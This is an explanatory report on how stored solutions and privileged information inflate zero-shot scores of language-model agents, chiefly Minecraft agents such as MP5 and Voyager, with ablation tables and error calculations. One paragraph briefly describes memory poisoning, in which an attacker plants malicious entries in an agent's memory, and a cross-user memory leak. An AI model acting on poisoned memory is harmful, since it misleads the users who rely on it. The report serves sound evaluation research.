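# Knowledge contamination in agent evaluation: how stored solutions and privileged information distort zero-shot scores

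## What a zero-shot score is meant to measure

Knowledge contamination occurs when an AI agent being tested has solutions that it did not work out during the test. These agents are built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, and they act in a game, a web browser or a codebase instead of only answering questions. Researchers usually grade them by success rate, the share of attempts that end with the task done. If the agent has had no practice at the task, they call the result a zero-shot score, and readers tend to take it as a measure of how well the agent reasons. Solutions saved from earlier runs can raise that score, as can privileged information, meaning facts about the environment that the agent could not have learned through its permitted observations and actions.

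Suppose two agents must each obtain a diamond in the video game Minecraft, where diamonds are hidden deep underground. One agent makes the tools it needs, digs down, tunnels until it finds diamond ore, and mines it. The other retrieves a plan that its software saved after an earlier success. The last step of that plan calls a routine that looks up the coordinates of diamond ore in the game's data and walks the agent there. Both agents get a diamond and score one success out of one.

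The two agents are invented, but the search routine and the saved plan both exist in real systems. *EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the second agent's routine as standard. A command such as mineBlock searches the loaded part of the world, picks a matching block without checking whether the agent could see it, and walks to it. The saved plan is a feature of agents such as MP5, which the next section describes. Neither is a fault in itself, and someone who only wants diamonds may well prefer the second agent. They become a problem when a reader infers from the agent's score that it can plan and search.

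### The parts of an agent

A language model takes in text and produces text. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes language models as stateless, meaning that they keep nothing from one call to the next. To play a game, a model needs software around it, which engineers call the harness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as the model plus the harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls tools, tracks the state of the task, and repeats this loop until the task ends.

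Minecraft agents tend to have similar parts. A planner, usually a prompted language model, breaks a goal such as "craft a stone pickaxe" into smaller steps. A controller carries out each step. In some agents the controller is a neural network that has learned to play from screen images, and in others it is handwritten code that steers the character directly. Tools are functions the model can call, such as mineBlock. A memory module saves material from past runs and retrieves it for new ones.

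Sumers and colleagues divide an agent's memory into four kinds. Working memory holds what the agent needs for its current decision. Episodic memory holds records of past runs, semantic memory holds facts about the world, and procedural memory holds know-how, partly in the model's weights and partly in the agent's code. A plan that once worked can therefore be stored in episodic memory as a record, or in procedural memory as a program the agent can run again. A collection of such programs is called a skill library. When a new task resembles an old one, the harness can copy the old plan into the prompt, which gives the model the answer before it has planned anything.

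A test of an agent therefore always tests the harness and the model together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines agent evaluation this way. *How good is your harness?* statistically separates the two contributions on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of technical tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. It finds that choosing the best harness gains about as much as choosing the best model. Some harnesses also suit some models better than others, so subtracting a fixed bonus for the harness would not isolate the model's ability.

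Stored solutions and privileged information are confounds, meaning that they vary along with the factor under study and could produce the same result by themselves. *MC-EvoBench* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from agents that are supposed to improve with experience. An agent may do better on its second task because a tool was still in its inventory, because its first run had altered the world, or because it started in a favourable spot. The agent with the saved plan might have found its diamond without help, but because of the confound, its success rate is not evidence either way.

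### Minecraft as a testbed

Minecraft suits this kind of research because it can generate new worlds and reproduce them exactly. An algorithm builds each world from a seed, which is a short number or piece of text. Researchers can use a new seed to test an agent on terrain that no agent has visited, then reuse it to test another agent under identical conditions. The game also sets no goal, so researchers can choose one.

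The goal they have most often chosen is the diamond, because the game forces a player through a long chain of steps to reach it. *VistaWise* (2025) sets the chain out. The player:

1. chops wood by hand and turns it into planks, sticks and a crafting table;
2. crafts a wooden pickaxe, which can break stone;
3. uses the stone to craft a furnace and a stone pickaxe, which can mine iron ore;
4. smelts the ore into ingots and crafts an iron pickaxe, which can mine diamond.

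Experienced human players do all this in less than 15 minutes, according to *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020). In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) present Dreamer as the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch without human data or a prepared sequence of lessons. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) still uses the task, grading agents on ten milestones that end with the diamond.

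The chain requires both planning and search. The recipes are the same in every world, but the location of the ore changes with the seed. A plan saved in one world ("wooden pickaxe, then stone, then iron") therefore works just as well in the next, so testing in a fresh world doesn't remove its advantage. Saved coordinates would be useless there, but a tool can look up new ones. An agent with both the saved plan and the tool avoids most of the planning and search.

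World settings also affect the score. *Optimus-1* (2024) gives the natural chance of diamond generation as 0.0846% in the version of the game it used, and raised it to 20% in its tests to reduce the effect of luck on the results. This change is sensible and openly stated, but it makes the search for a diamond much easier than in an unmodified world.

Many of these experiments run on MineDojo, a simulator and task collection that Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *MINEDOJO*, built on top of Minecraft. It includes 1,581 tasks that a program can grade automatically, "obtain 1 diamond" among them. Fan and colleagues define each such task as a tuple

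T = (G, 𝒢, I, f_S, f_R).

Here G is the goal in English, 𝒢 is optional text with hints or recipes, I is the set of starting conditions (inventory, terrain, weather), f_S is the test for success, and f_R is an optional reward for partial progress. The success test, f_S: s_t → {0, 1}, takes only the state of the world at time t and returns yes or no. Since the history of the run is not an input, the two diamonds in the opening example count the same. An experimenter can use I to empty the agent's inventory before a test, but no term in the tuple covers the contents of the agent's memory module, so the experimenter has to decide whether to empty that as well.

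Mineflayer, a programming interface for Minecraft bots, also recurs in this literature. It lets a programmer make a bot dig, craft or fight with a line of JavaScript instead of simulating a mouse and keyboard. PrismarineJS's documentation for *Mineflayer* lists "Milliseconds to find any block" among its features. This is convenient for a hobbyist's bot, but it supplies the answer in a test of whether an agent can find things. A later section traces how such facts reach an agent's decisions. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) ran an influential agent of the same name on MineDojo, with Mineflayer as its controls. They declined to compare it with agents that play from screen pixels, saying that the comparison would be unfair and that they were studying learning over time, not perception.

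### What "zero-shot" rules out

The term "zero-shot" has several meanings, and an agent can meet one but not another. In work on prompting, it describes only the text the model receives. Sumers and colleagues contrast a zero-shot prompt, which contains only the question, with a few-shot prompt, which puts worked question-and-answer examples before the question. By this standard, a MineDojo run that included the hint text 𝒢 would be hard to call zero-shot, since for some tasks the hints amount to a numbered solution. Fan and colleagues left the hints out when they tested their own agent.

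In an older and stricter usage, zero-shot means that the model has had no training on the task at all. This is almost impossible to achieve for Minecraft with a modern language model. Fan and colleagues collected more than 730,000 YouTube videos about the game, 6,735 wiki pages and over 340,000 Reddit posts, all from the open web, and the wiki has detailed recipes for every object players can craft. The training data of a model trained on web text very probably includes instructions for making an iron pickaxe. Even an agent with an empty memory could therefore succeed because of knowledge from pretraining, which a later section discusses.

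Research on agents adds two more conditions, that the agent has not attempted the task before and that it faces a new world. Voyager shows that a test can meet these two conditions without meeting the others. To test what they call zero-shot generalization, Wang, Xie and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, placed it in a newly generated world, and gave it tasks it had not seen, such as making a compass. They let it keep its skill library, the programs it had saved from its own earlier successes, because they wanted to know whether learned skills carry over. They also ran Voyager without the library and reported both versions under the same zero-shot heading in one table.

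So the zero-shot label covers both an agent that starts with only its model and tools and one that also has working code for many of the steps. Using old skills on a new task is acceptable, as it is for human players, but it becomes a problem when someone compares Voyager's score with that of an agent without a memory and attributes the difference to better reasoning. In this report, zero-shot performance means success on a task without earlier attempts at it or worked solutions to it. A saved plan for the whole task breaks that condition. Saved programs for parts of the task are a less clear case, and how much they matter depends on how much of the task they cover.

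### Knowledge contamination and its namesakes

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, February 2026) uses the phrase "knowledge contamination" in the sense meant here. Wang, He and Lu considered MP5 as a baseline agent for a study of human help. MP5's memory module stores the breakdowns of tasks it completed in earlier runs, which gives the planner "solutions not derived from its intrinsic reasoning". They concluded that this confounds any measurement of zero-shot performance, so they removed the module. They treated MP5's access to exact resource coordinates as a separate problem, which they called privileged information. The distinction is useful in practice because each problem needs its own fix, since an agent with an empty memory can still read coordinates through a tool.

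In most writing on AI, "contamination" on its own refers to a model's training data. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) distinguishes two degrees of it. In task contamination, the model has trained on many examples of the same type as the test. For example, if one model has seen three school mathematics problems of a certain style and another has seen 10,000, the next such problem may require real reasoning from the first but little more than habit from the second. In test-data contamination, which is more severe, the training set contains the test questions or close copies of them, so the model can answer from recall. Either kind can inflate a score, as a stored solution does. But an experimenter cannot simply delete the effect of training data from a model's weights, so the usual remedy is to write new questions. A stored solution is in the harness, so the experimenter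 can remove it and rerun the same test, which makes its effect much easier to measure.

In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious entries in an agent's memory so that later runs go wrong. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a related failure without an attacker, in which information from one user of a shared agent spoils another user's results. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to count last year's patients and specifies that "last year" means the past 12 months, and the agent stores this definition. When a different user later asks about last year and means the calendar year, the agent applies the stored definition and returns 2 instead of the correct 0. With no safeguards on the shared memory, information from other users changed the outcome in 57% to 71% of the test runs, all on tasks that the agent had solved without it.

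Unlike those two problems, in which entries that are wrong for the later task make the agent perform worse, knowledge contamination involves correct entries that make it perform better. A filter that screens memory for false or out-of-place material would not remove a correct saved plan, and users would have no reason to complain about it.

The concern is older than the phrase. Yi and colleagues cite research on simulated robots that must travel to a given point. With a perfect GPS and compass, the task is essentially solved, but without that sensor most of the difficulty returns. In Minecraft, researchers had already tested the role of memory in 2023 by running Voyager without its library. Yi and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to limit what an agent knows about its surroundings. ADAM's designers removed hidden game data from the planner's input, and the designers of the simulator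 MineLand restricted the camera's range and instructed the model to ask only about blocks in view. Wang, He and Lu addressed both problems in one agent by rebuilding MP5 without its memory and without its coordinates.

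## The Minecraft agent MP5 and its stripped-down version

In *MP5*, Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) designed a Minecraft agent to work mainly from what it sees on the screen. They objected that earlier language-model agents had made the game easier by assuming that the agent knows everything about its surroundings. Wang, He and Lu rebuilt MP5 without the memory and the coordinates and called this version MP5-core. On tasks with the same number of steps, MP5 succeeds 76% of the time and MP5-core 10%. The published results do not support attributing this whole difference to contamination, and an experiment in *MP5* suggests that the agent's stored solutions mattered fairly little.

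### The five modules

MP5 divides its work among five modules. The Parser breaks a task into an ordered list of sub-objectives. For a wooden pickaxe, these are to collect logs, then craft planks, sticks, a crafting table, and the pickaxe. The Planner turns each sub-objective into a sequence of actions, and the Performer, which is handwritten code, carries them out in the game. The Percipient answers questions about the image on the screen. The Patroller uses those answers and the agent's inventory to check whether an action has worked. If it hasn't, the Patroller sends the reason back to the Planner, which makes a new plan.

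Qin and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 for the Parser, the Planner and the Patroller. For the Percipient, they trained a smaller model on 500,000 image-text pairs from Minecraft. Their supplement shows how the parts interact when the task is to find a sheep on the plains. The Planner's plan is a single action, "Find". As the agent walks, the Patroller repeatedly queries the Percipient about what is in view. At one point a sheep is in view, but in a forest, so the agent keeps walking. It stops when the Percipient reports both a sheep and plains. When Qin and colleagues cut the Performer off from this exchange, the agent failed every game because it could no longer detect when to end an action.

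The Performer has ten actions, including Find, Move, Mine and Craft. To find something, it walks forward, jumps over obstacles, and turns if it can't get past one. It crafts with a single command, whereas a human player has to open the inventory and drag the ingredients into place. Besides the screen image, the agent receives its position, its inventory, and the contents of the 3 × 3 × 3 cube of blocks around it. Yi and colleagues found that MP5's released controller picks its movement targets from a block grid that includes blocks hidden from view (discussed two sections below).

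### Two memories

MP5 has two separate memories, and only one of them holds stored solutions.

The Parser uses the Knowledge Memory when it breaks down a task. Qin and colleagues filled this memory with text from the online wiki, crafting recipes from MineDojo, and players' tips from Reddit. The harness converts each entry into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieves the entry closest to the current sub-objective. If no entry is close enough, the researchers write the missing knowledge themselves and add it to the memory. They don't report how often they did this, or whether they did it during the tests. If they did it during the tests, the agent sometimes got facts it lacked from a person.

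The Planner uses the Performer Memory, despite its name. Whenever the agent completes a sub-objective, the harness saves its description, its place in the list, and the actions that worked. When the Planner gets a new sub-objective, the harness finds the two most similar saved descriptions and copies their action sequences into the prompt.

The supplement includes one such prompt. The agent needs three planks and two sticks for a wooden pickaxe, and it has two planks, two sticks and a log. The harness retrieves saved plans for making a crafting table and for turning two logs into eight planks. The Planner outputs two steps, which are to craft four planks from the log and then craft the pickaxe. The first step repeats an action from the saved plank plan, run once instead of twice. The prompt also includes the pickaxe's recipe, so the Planner had little left to work out.

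However, both retrieved plans match steps that the agent had completed earlier in the same game. The agent may have stored them during that game rather than in a previous run, which would not be contamination.

Wang, He and Lu write that MP5's memory "caches successful task decompositions from previous runs". This doesn't quite match either memory. The Knowledge Memory helps the Parser decompose tasks, but contains reference material, not results of earlier runs. The Performer Memory does contain results, but each entry covers a single sub-objective, and the Planner receives it only after the Parser has made the list. A whole decomposition could be pieced together from the saved positions, but the harness doesn't do that. The criticism therefore applies to the Performer Memory in a weaker form, because it can supply saved solutions to steps but not to whole tasks.

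It is also unclear which memory they removed. They write that they took out "the memory module", but in the caption to their diagram of MP5-core they mention only the Knowledge Memory. Taken literally, the caption means the agent lost its reference material but kept its stored solutions. They probably removed both, because the saved action sequences consist of commands for the old Performer, which they replaced.

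As worded, the criticism would also apply to some other agents. *StructAgent* (2026) describes a Minecraft memory bank covering 613 items. Given an item's name, it returns the complete chain of steps for making it, minus any the agent's inventory already covers. Its designers built it from recipes, a list of actions such as mining and smelting, and another agent's successful runs. The lookup doesn't use a language model, so an agent with this memory can follow the right crafting chain even if its model couldn't have planned it.

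### MP5's own ablation

Qin and colleagues removed each of MP5's memories to test what it contributes, which makes MP5 more informative than most agents of its time. They used 25 tasks, grouped into five levels by the minimum number of sub-objectives each requires. The agent started each game with an empty inventory at a random place in a random world. It had 10 minutes of game time, and dying counted as failure. The table gives average success rates in percent.

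| Level | Sub-objectives | Both memories | No Performer Memory | No Knowledge Memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1–3 | 96.00 | 96.00 | 84.00 | 82.67 |
| Wooden | 4–5 | 88.67 | 87.33 | 58.00 | 56.00 |
| Stone | 6–9 | 76.00 | 67.33 | 6.00 | 2.67 |
| Iron | 10–11 | 52.00 | 47.33 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Diamond | 12 or more | 22.00 | 16.67 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

These scores are from 2023. In the 2026 tests by Yi and colleagues, three mid-sized models with standard tools reached a diamond in most runs. The scores matter here for the comparison between the columns.

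Most of MP5's success depended on its Knowledge Memory. Without it, success at crafting a stone pickaxe fell from 80% to about 3%, and the agent never obtained iron. Qin and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't tell where iron ore was likely to be. This kind of reference material is not a stored solution, though a player's tip listing the steps to a stone pickaxe would be close to one.

Removing the Performer Memory made much less difference. The largest gap is 8.67 points, at the Stone level, and there is none at the Basic level. Qin and colleagues call the decrease "not significant" and say that the saved plans serve mainly as a reference, while the agent still relies mostly on the Planner. They give no margins of error, but readers can calculate them from the number of games.

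Each task had 30 games and each level has five tasks, which makes 150 games per level. At the Diamond level, the agent succeeded 33 times with the Performer Memory and 25 times without it. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, each from n games, the usual approximation for a 95% interval around the difference is

(p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

With p₁ = 0.22, p₂ = 0.1667 and n = 150, the difference is 5.3 ± 8.9 points, or about −3.6 to 14.3. The saved plans may have helped a good deal at this level or done slight harm. Even at the Stone level, the interval runs from about −1.5 to 18.8.

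Across all 25 tasks, with the levels combined, the agent succeeded in 502 of 750 games with the Performer Memory and 472 of 750 without it, a gap of 4.0 points (interval about −0.8 to 8.8). This calculation treats all games as alike, so it counts the difference between easy and hard levels as noise. Computing the error within each level and then averaging gives a narrower interval, about 0.1 to 7.9, which just excludes zero.

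I would not put much weight on that exclusion, since it depends on a number that is probably a misprint.

The five Diamond-level rates printed for the agent without the Performer Memory average 18.67%, but the printed mean is 16.67%. Redstone is the outlier at 26.67%, which is higher than the 20% the agent scored with the memory. If the redstone figure is right, the agent had 28 successes instead of 25, the overall gap shrinks to 3.6 points, and the interval includes zero again.

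The games may also not be independent. With both memories, five tasks (wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, furnace, stone pickaxe and glass) have a success rate of exactly 80%, which would be a surprising coincidence if each task had its own 30 games. Perhaps Qin and colleagues counted several items within the same playthrough, in which case all of these intervals are too narrow.

The best estimate is that the Performer Memory added about four points to MP5's average score, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The difference may not measure contamination, because Qin and colleagues don't say whether they emptied the memory between games. If they did, any gain came from reusing solutions within a single game, not from earlier runs.

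### MP5-core

Wang, He and Lu built MP5-core by removing MP5's memory, replacing GPT-4 with Alibaba's model Qwen-plus, and replacing the Performer with MineDreamer, a controller that sees only the screen.

In *MineDreamer*, Zhou, Qin and colleagues (2024) designed this controller to follow short written instructions such as "chop a tree". One model takes the instruction and the current image and generates a picture of how the scene should look a little later. A second model converts that picture into a signal for a third, which outputs key presses and mouse movements. The cycle repeats with a new image. The controller receives no coordinates or data about surrounding blocks, so it avoids the privileged information that Wang, He and Lu objected to.

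There was also a practical reason to change the controller. According to the GitHub notes for *MP5* (2024), the released code leaves out the handwritten interface to the game, so users should write their own or use MineDreamer. Anyone rebuilding MP5 from the public code therefore had to replace that interface.

MP5-core succeeded on 100% of easy tasks, 64% of medium tasks and 10% of hard tasks. It never mined iron ore. Wang, He and Lu sorted their tasks by number of steps in the same way as Qin and colleagues, so these three levels correspond to MP5's first three. The table compares the success rates in percent.

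| Sub-objectives | MP5 | MP5 with neither memory | MP5-core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 96.00 | 82.67 | 100 |
| 4–5 | 88.67 | 56.00 | 64 |
| 6–9 | 76.00 | 2.67 | 10 |

The drop from 76% to 10% is far too large to be chance. If the 15 tasks divide evenly among the three levels, 10% is 5 successes in 50 trials, with a 95% interval of about 4% to 21%. The cause of the drop is hard to identify.

The new controller could account for much of the difference. Zhou and colleagues made the task easier when they tested MineDreamer on diamonds. They gave the agent a diamond pickaxe and night vision, turned off hostile monsters, and switched its instruction from digging down to tunnelling sideways once it was deep enough. It obtained a diamond in 10% of 50 trials. MP5 had to make its own tools first and still mined diamond ore in 30% of its games, though the two studies set up their worlds differently.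 MineDreamer also had no crafting command in those tests, so it had to craft by moving the mouse pointer around the inventory screen. The only crafted item in the training data for its image-generating model was wooden planks. If MP5-core crafts in the same way, it needs a series of mouse operations to make a stone pickaxe, whereas MP5 used single commands for crafting.

The change of language model could matter too. When Qin and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with the weaker GPT-3.5 in the Planner alone, success at the Stone level fell from 76% to 42%. Qwen-plus may be better or worse than GPT-3.5 at planning, and Wang, He and Lu don't report a version of MP5 in which only the language model was changed.

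Removing both memories, with everything else in place, cut MP5's score at the Stone level by 73 points, to 2.67%. Adding the 34 points lost with the weaker Planner gives 107, more than MP5's original 76, so the effects must overlap and MP5-core's drop cannot be divided between them by subtraction. Separating them would take runs that change one factor at a time, which a later section describes.

The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to the three changes. MP5-core did better than the memory-free MP5 at all three levels, even though its controller had the harder job. This may be partly because Wang, He and Lu chose 15 tasks of their own. The time limits may also have contributed, since MP5 had 10 minutes of game time for a whole task, while MP5-core had a step limit for each sub-task and could retry after a failure.

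Even so, to the extent that memory explains MP5-core's low score, the missing wiki pages and recipes are a more likely cause than the missing solutions. In one typical failure that Wang, He and Lu describe, the agent tries to mine stone with its bare hands because the planner lacks the information that stone requires a pickaxe. MP5's Knowledge Memory held facts of this kind. A saved plan could also have supplied the fact, but in MP5's own ablation, the agent scored only 6% at the Stone level when it had the Performer Memory's saved plans but no Knowledge Memory. The other typical failure involves the controller, which searched for wood in a desert until its time ran out.

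MP5-core was still a reasonable baseline for the study it served. Wang, He and Lu wanted to measure how much a human expert can help an agent, and they controlled that comparison with some care. They ran every trial in a newly generated world. If the agent failed more than three times in a row, a help-seeking module questioned a human expert and turned the answers into a new plan. They trained this module only on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions unrelated to Minecraft, so it could learn from training how to ask for help but not how to make a pickaxe.

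With the better version of the module, success on hard tasks rose from 10% to 82%. When Wang, He and Lu left the module out and showed the expert a log of what the agent had done, success still reached 68%, so most of the gain came from what the experts knew. Some of that knowledge, such as using a wooden pickaxe for stone, was the kind the Knowledge Memory had contained. Wang, He and Lu argue that a wiki can supply a recipe but can't detect that an agent is wandering on the surface and tell it to dig down. They may well be right, but they did not test a version with the Knowledge Memory put back, which would have shown how much of the 72-point gain required a person.

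## How stored solutions raise a score

MP5's saved plans probably added only a few points to its score, but stored solutions can have a much larger effect. In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that one language model scored from 42% to 61% on the same robot tasks, depending on which library of saved programs it started with. For a library to have this effect, the harness must save a solution, retrieve it at the right moment, and show it to the model.

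### From one success to the next prompt

Voyager, a 2023 Minecraft agent, stores its solutions as short, readable programs. Suppose its task is to craft a stone shovel. GPT-4 writes a JavaScript function, the harness runs it in the game, and the game returns a message such as "I need: 2 more stick". GPT-4 revises the function and tries again, for up to four rounds.

After each round, a second instance of GPT-4 takes the task and the agent's current state, including its inventory, and checks whether the program worked. If the program passes, the harness saves it in the skill library. The check makes mistakes. Wang, Xie and colleagues report that it sometimes failed to recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider. A mistake like this only keeps a working program out of the library, but passing a failed program would add it to the library. When they removed the check,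 the agent discovered 73% fewer kinds of item.

GPT-3.5 writes a description of the program, and the harness stores the description's embedding alongside the code to make the program easy to find. When a new task arrives, GPT-3.5 drafts a general suggestion for solving it. The harness combines this suggestion with the latest feedback from the game, finds the five programs whose descriptions best match the combined text, and copies them into GPT-4's prompt. GPT-4 can call a saved program unchanged, adapt it, or ignore it. If the new task is to make a stone axe, GPT-4 can reuse the shovel program and change little more than the item's name and the amount of stone.

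Later systems use much the same cycle. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on changing skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026. It divides the process into stages such as proposal, verification, storage, retrieval and maintenance. The entries may be programs, written lessons, or small add-ons to a model's weights. Li warns that agents can use their skills frequently but benefit little, and that simple retrieval can get worse as a library grows. A lookup like Voyager's returns the five nearest programs even if none fits the task.

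### Four routes to a higher score

A stored solution raises a score most directly through replay, in which the agent meets a task it has already solved and repeats the solution. *SEA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn between tasks, checks for replay by comparing exact repeats of a task with similar tasks. If an agent becomes more efficient only on the repeats, *SEA-Eval* attributes the gain to rote memorisation. Replay is also a problem in published results. Wang, Li and colleagues say that the designers of CaP-X, a system in which agents program robots, tested its skill library on the same tasks they had used to build it.

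An agent can also assemble a solution to a new task from saved solutions to its parts. In one of the *SEAR* experiments, the model Kimi-k3 had to program a simulated robot arm to put a Rubik's cube and a banana in a bowl. Without a library, its program lowered the gripper onto the banana and failed in all ten test scenes. With the library, its program succeeded in all ten by calling a grasping routine that the model had written for an earlier banana task. The routine finds the banana's long axis and pinches across it. Skill libraries are meant for this kind of reuse, and a reader can learn more about the agent from it than from replay. But the score still doesn't measure zero-shot performance on the grasp, which was the hard part.

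An agent can assemble a solution from stored material without copying much of it. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) describes a robot agent whose memory holds positions from past runs and written lessons about procedures and error recovery. In the median successful run on a new layout, only 11% of the points the agent moved its arm to were within a centimetre of any stored position. On 12 tasks that test generalisation, the agent succeeded 52% of the time in both the standard and the randomised versions, while the same model scored 33% and 28% zero-shot. The lessons seem to have helped the model respond to what it saw, which replaying stored movements could not have done.

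Memory can also raise a score by selecting the best of many past attempts. Consider an agent that succeeds at every task 20% of the time and practises each one five times before the test. If the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

The harness saves the agent's successful solutions to tasks that appear again in the test. If the agent replays these solutions perfectly, it scores 67%, although it would still solve only 20% of tasks it had not practised.

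For a given average success rate, this formula gives an upper limit, because it assumes that all tasks are equally hard. An agent that always solves one task in five and never solves the others also averages 20%, but extra attempts don't help it. Real agents fall between these extremes. *Hippo* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol without a memory on four websites from WebArena, a set of tasks for web agents. The model succeeded in 64.3% of attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have solved more than 99.9% of them. Perfect replay of its successes would therefore have added about 9 points, compared with the formula's upper limit of 36.

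A saved plan also rarely works perfectly when the world changes. An agent may have found a diamond because one happened to be near its starting point, so the same plan may fail in a world without a diamond there.

Extra attempts can look like learning even when an agent's memory has no solutions to the test tasks. In *AGENT KB*, Tang, Qin and colleagues (2025) built a store of problem-solving experience from about 7,500 tasks in four datasets and tested it on GAIA, a separate set of 165 questions that require research and tool use. They report that the store raised GPT-4.1's score by 18.79 points, from 55.15% to 73.94%, but the first figure allows one attempt per question and the second allows three, with one success enough. With three attempts and no store, GPT-4.1 scored 68.48%, which leaves a gain of 5.46 points. For Claude 3.7, the same correction reduces the gain from 16.36 points to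 2.42. These smaller gains also include other improvements, such as corrections to answer format.

Finally, solutions can leak from one test item to the next. If the harness keeps writing to memory during a benchmark, the agent can use what it learned on the first 199 items when it reaches item 200. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (2026) measures this effect for agents that explore a simulated scene to answer questions about it. It puts all the questions about a scene in a fixed sequence, then compares the agent's accuracy when it keeps its memory with its accuracy when its memory is reset before each question. Keeping the memory is realistic for a household robot, which would remember the kitchen between requests, but the resulting score isn't comparable with one from an agent that starts each item afresh.

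Leakage can also reveal the test instructions. Wang, Li and colleagues wanted to start some agents with an existing library but no knowledge of their upcoming tasks. When they audited the libraries, they found that one contained a hidden instruction, "Turn on the stove", word for word. Another contained matches for 27 of the 160 instructions in one task set, so they could not use that library.

### What a single average hides

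All four routes have the same effect on the final score, which becomes an average over tasks for which the memory has something useful and tasks for which it doesn't. Let h be the share of tasks with a usable entry, s₁ the success rate with such an entry, and s₀ the success rate without one. Then

measured score = h·s₁ + (1 − h)·s₀.

If s₀ = 0.30, s₁ = 0.90 and h = 0.5, the measured score is 0.60, twice the agent's zero-shot rate. An agent with usable entries for every task and s₁ = 0.60 gets the same score, as does an agent that solves 60% of tasks with an empty memory. On tasks that none of them had practised, the last agent would still score 0.60, while the first would fall to 0.30.

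The gain from memory is h(s₁ − s₀), so a small gain can come from a small h or a small difference between s₁ and s₀. MP5's gain of about four points could mean that its memory seldom had a relevant plan, or that the plans added little to what GPT-4 could work out without them. Retrieval logs would not be enough to tell which explanation is right, because most harnesses retrieve something for every task, and h counts only usable entries.

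The formula also assumes that tasks with entries are as hard as tasks without them. Usually they are easier, since the agent had to solve them once in order to save anything. Suppose the agent's unaided success rate is 50% on the easier half of the tasks and 10% on the harder half, which still averages 30%. If the memory covers only the easier half and raises success there to 90%, the measured score is

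0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.50.

A researcher who compared tasks that had an entry in the memory with tasks that didn't would see scores of 90% and 10% and attribute an 80-point gain to the memory. Its true effect is 40 points on the tasks it covers and 20 points overall. To avoid this error, the researcher has to run the same tasks with and without the memory.

### Voyager's unseen tasks

In the zero-shot test described earlier, Wang, Xie and colleagues ran the same tasks in a new world with and without Voyager's skill library. They also tested AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent they had adapted to Minecraft. Each agent had three attempts at each of four tasks and up to 50 prompting rounds per attempt. GPT-4 first divided each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT. The table gives the number of successes, with the average number of rounds in brackets.

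| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without library | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 3 of 3 (19) | 2 of 3 (36) | 1 of 3 (39) | 0 of 3 |
| Golden sword | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (30) | 1 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 |
| Lava bucket | 3 of 3 (21) | 3 of 3 (27) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Compass | 3 of 3 (18) | 3 of 3 (26) | 2 of 3 (30) | 0 of 3 |

The library made almost no difference to Voyager's success rate, which was 12 of 12 with it and 11 of 12 without it, because the agent could already do these tasks. But Voyager finished faster with the library, in 18 to 21 rounds on average instead of 26 to 36. This saving doesn't account for the rounds spent building the library. Voyager's exploration runs lasted 160 rounds, so at a saving of about 11 rounds per task, a library from one such run would have to be used on about 15 tasks to save as many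 rounds as it took to build.

AutoGPT, which had more to gain, failed all 12 attempts on its own and succeeded in 4 of 12 with Voyager's library. With so few attempts, a difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time, so the evidence is only suggestive. If the effect is real, it is a clear example of an agent succeeding with solutions it did not derive, because Voyager had written all of the saved code. The table also shows that the library can't explain most of Voyager's lead over AutoGPT, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts without it. A more likely cause is Voyager's check on its own success, which AutoGPT lacked.

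The four tasks were "unseen" in that the finished items were new to the agent, but many of the steps were familiar. A player needs an iron pickaxe to mine diamond, gold, or the redstone used in a compass, and needs iron to make a bucket. Voyager had made iron tools in all three of its exploration runs, so its library very likely had working code for much of each task. One run had also produced a diamond tool, so if the library came from that run, the diamond pickaxe was hardly new.

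The new world was also less of an obstacle than it may appear, because Voyager's programs call functions that locate blocks for the agent (discussed in the next section).

Voyager's results without the library are a better measure of how well it solves these tasks from scratch, and in this case they are nearly as good as its results with the library.

### Agents follow what they retrieve

Whether a stored solution helps also depends on how closely the model follows it. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* with three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. EHRAgent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about patient records, AgentDriver plans a car's path for the next few seconds, and CIC-IoT Agent identifies attacks in network traffic. Each started with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 test tasks. For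 every task, the harness retrieved the one to four most similar past cases and put them in the prompt.

Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding new entries. The first added nothing, and the second saved every attempt. Under a "coarse" rule, a language model judged which attempts to save. Under a "strict" rule, the harness saved only attempts that matched the correct answer or, for driving, came close enough to it. The table gives success rates in percent.

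| Rule for adding entries | EHRAgent | AgentDriver | CIC-IoT Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add nothing | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Add everything | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Coarse | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
| Strict | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

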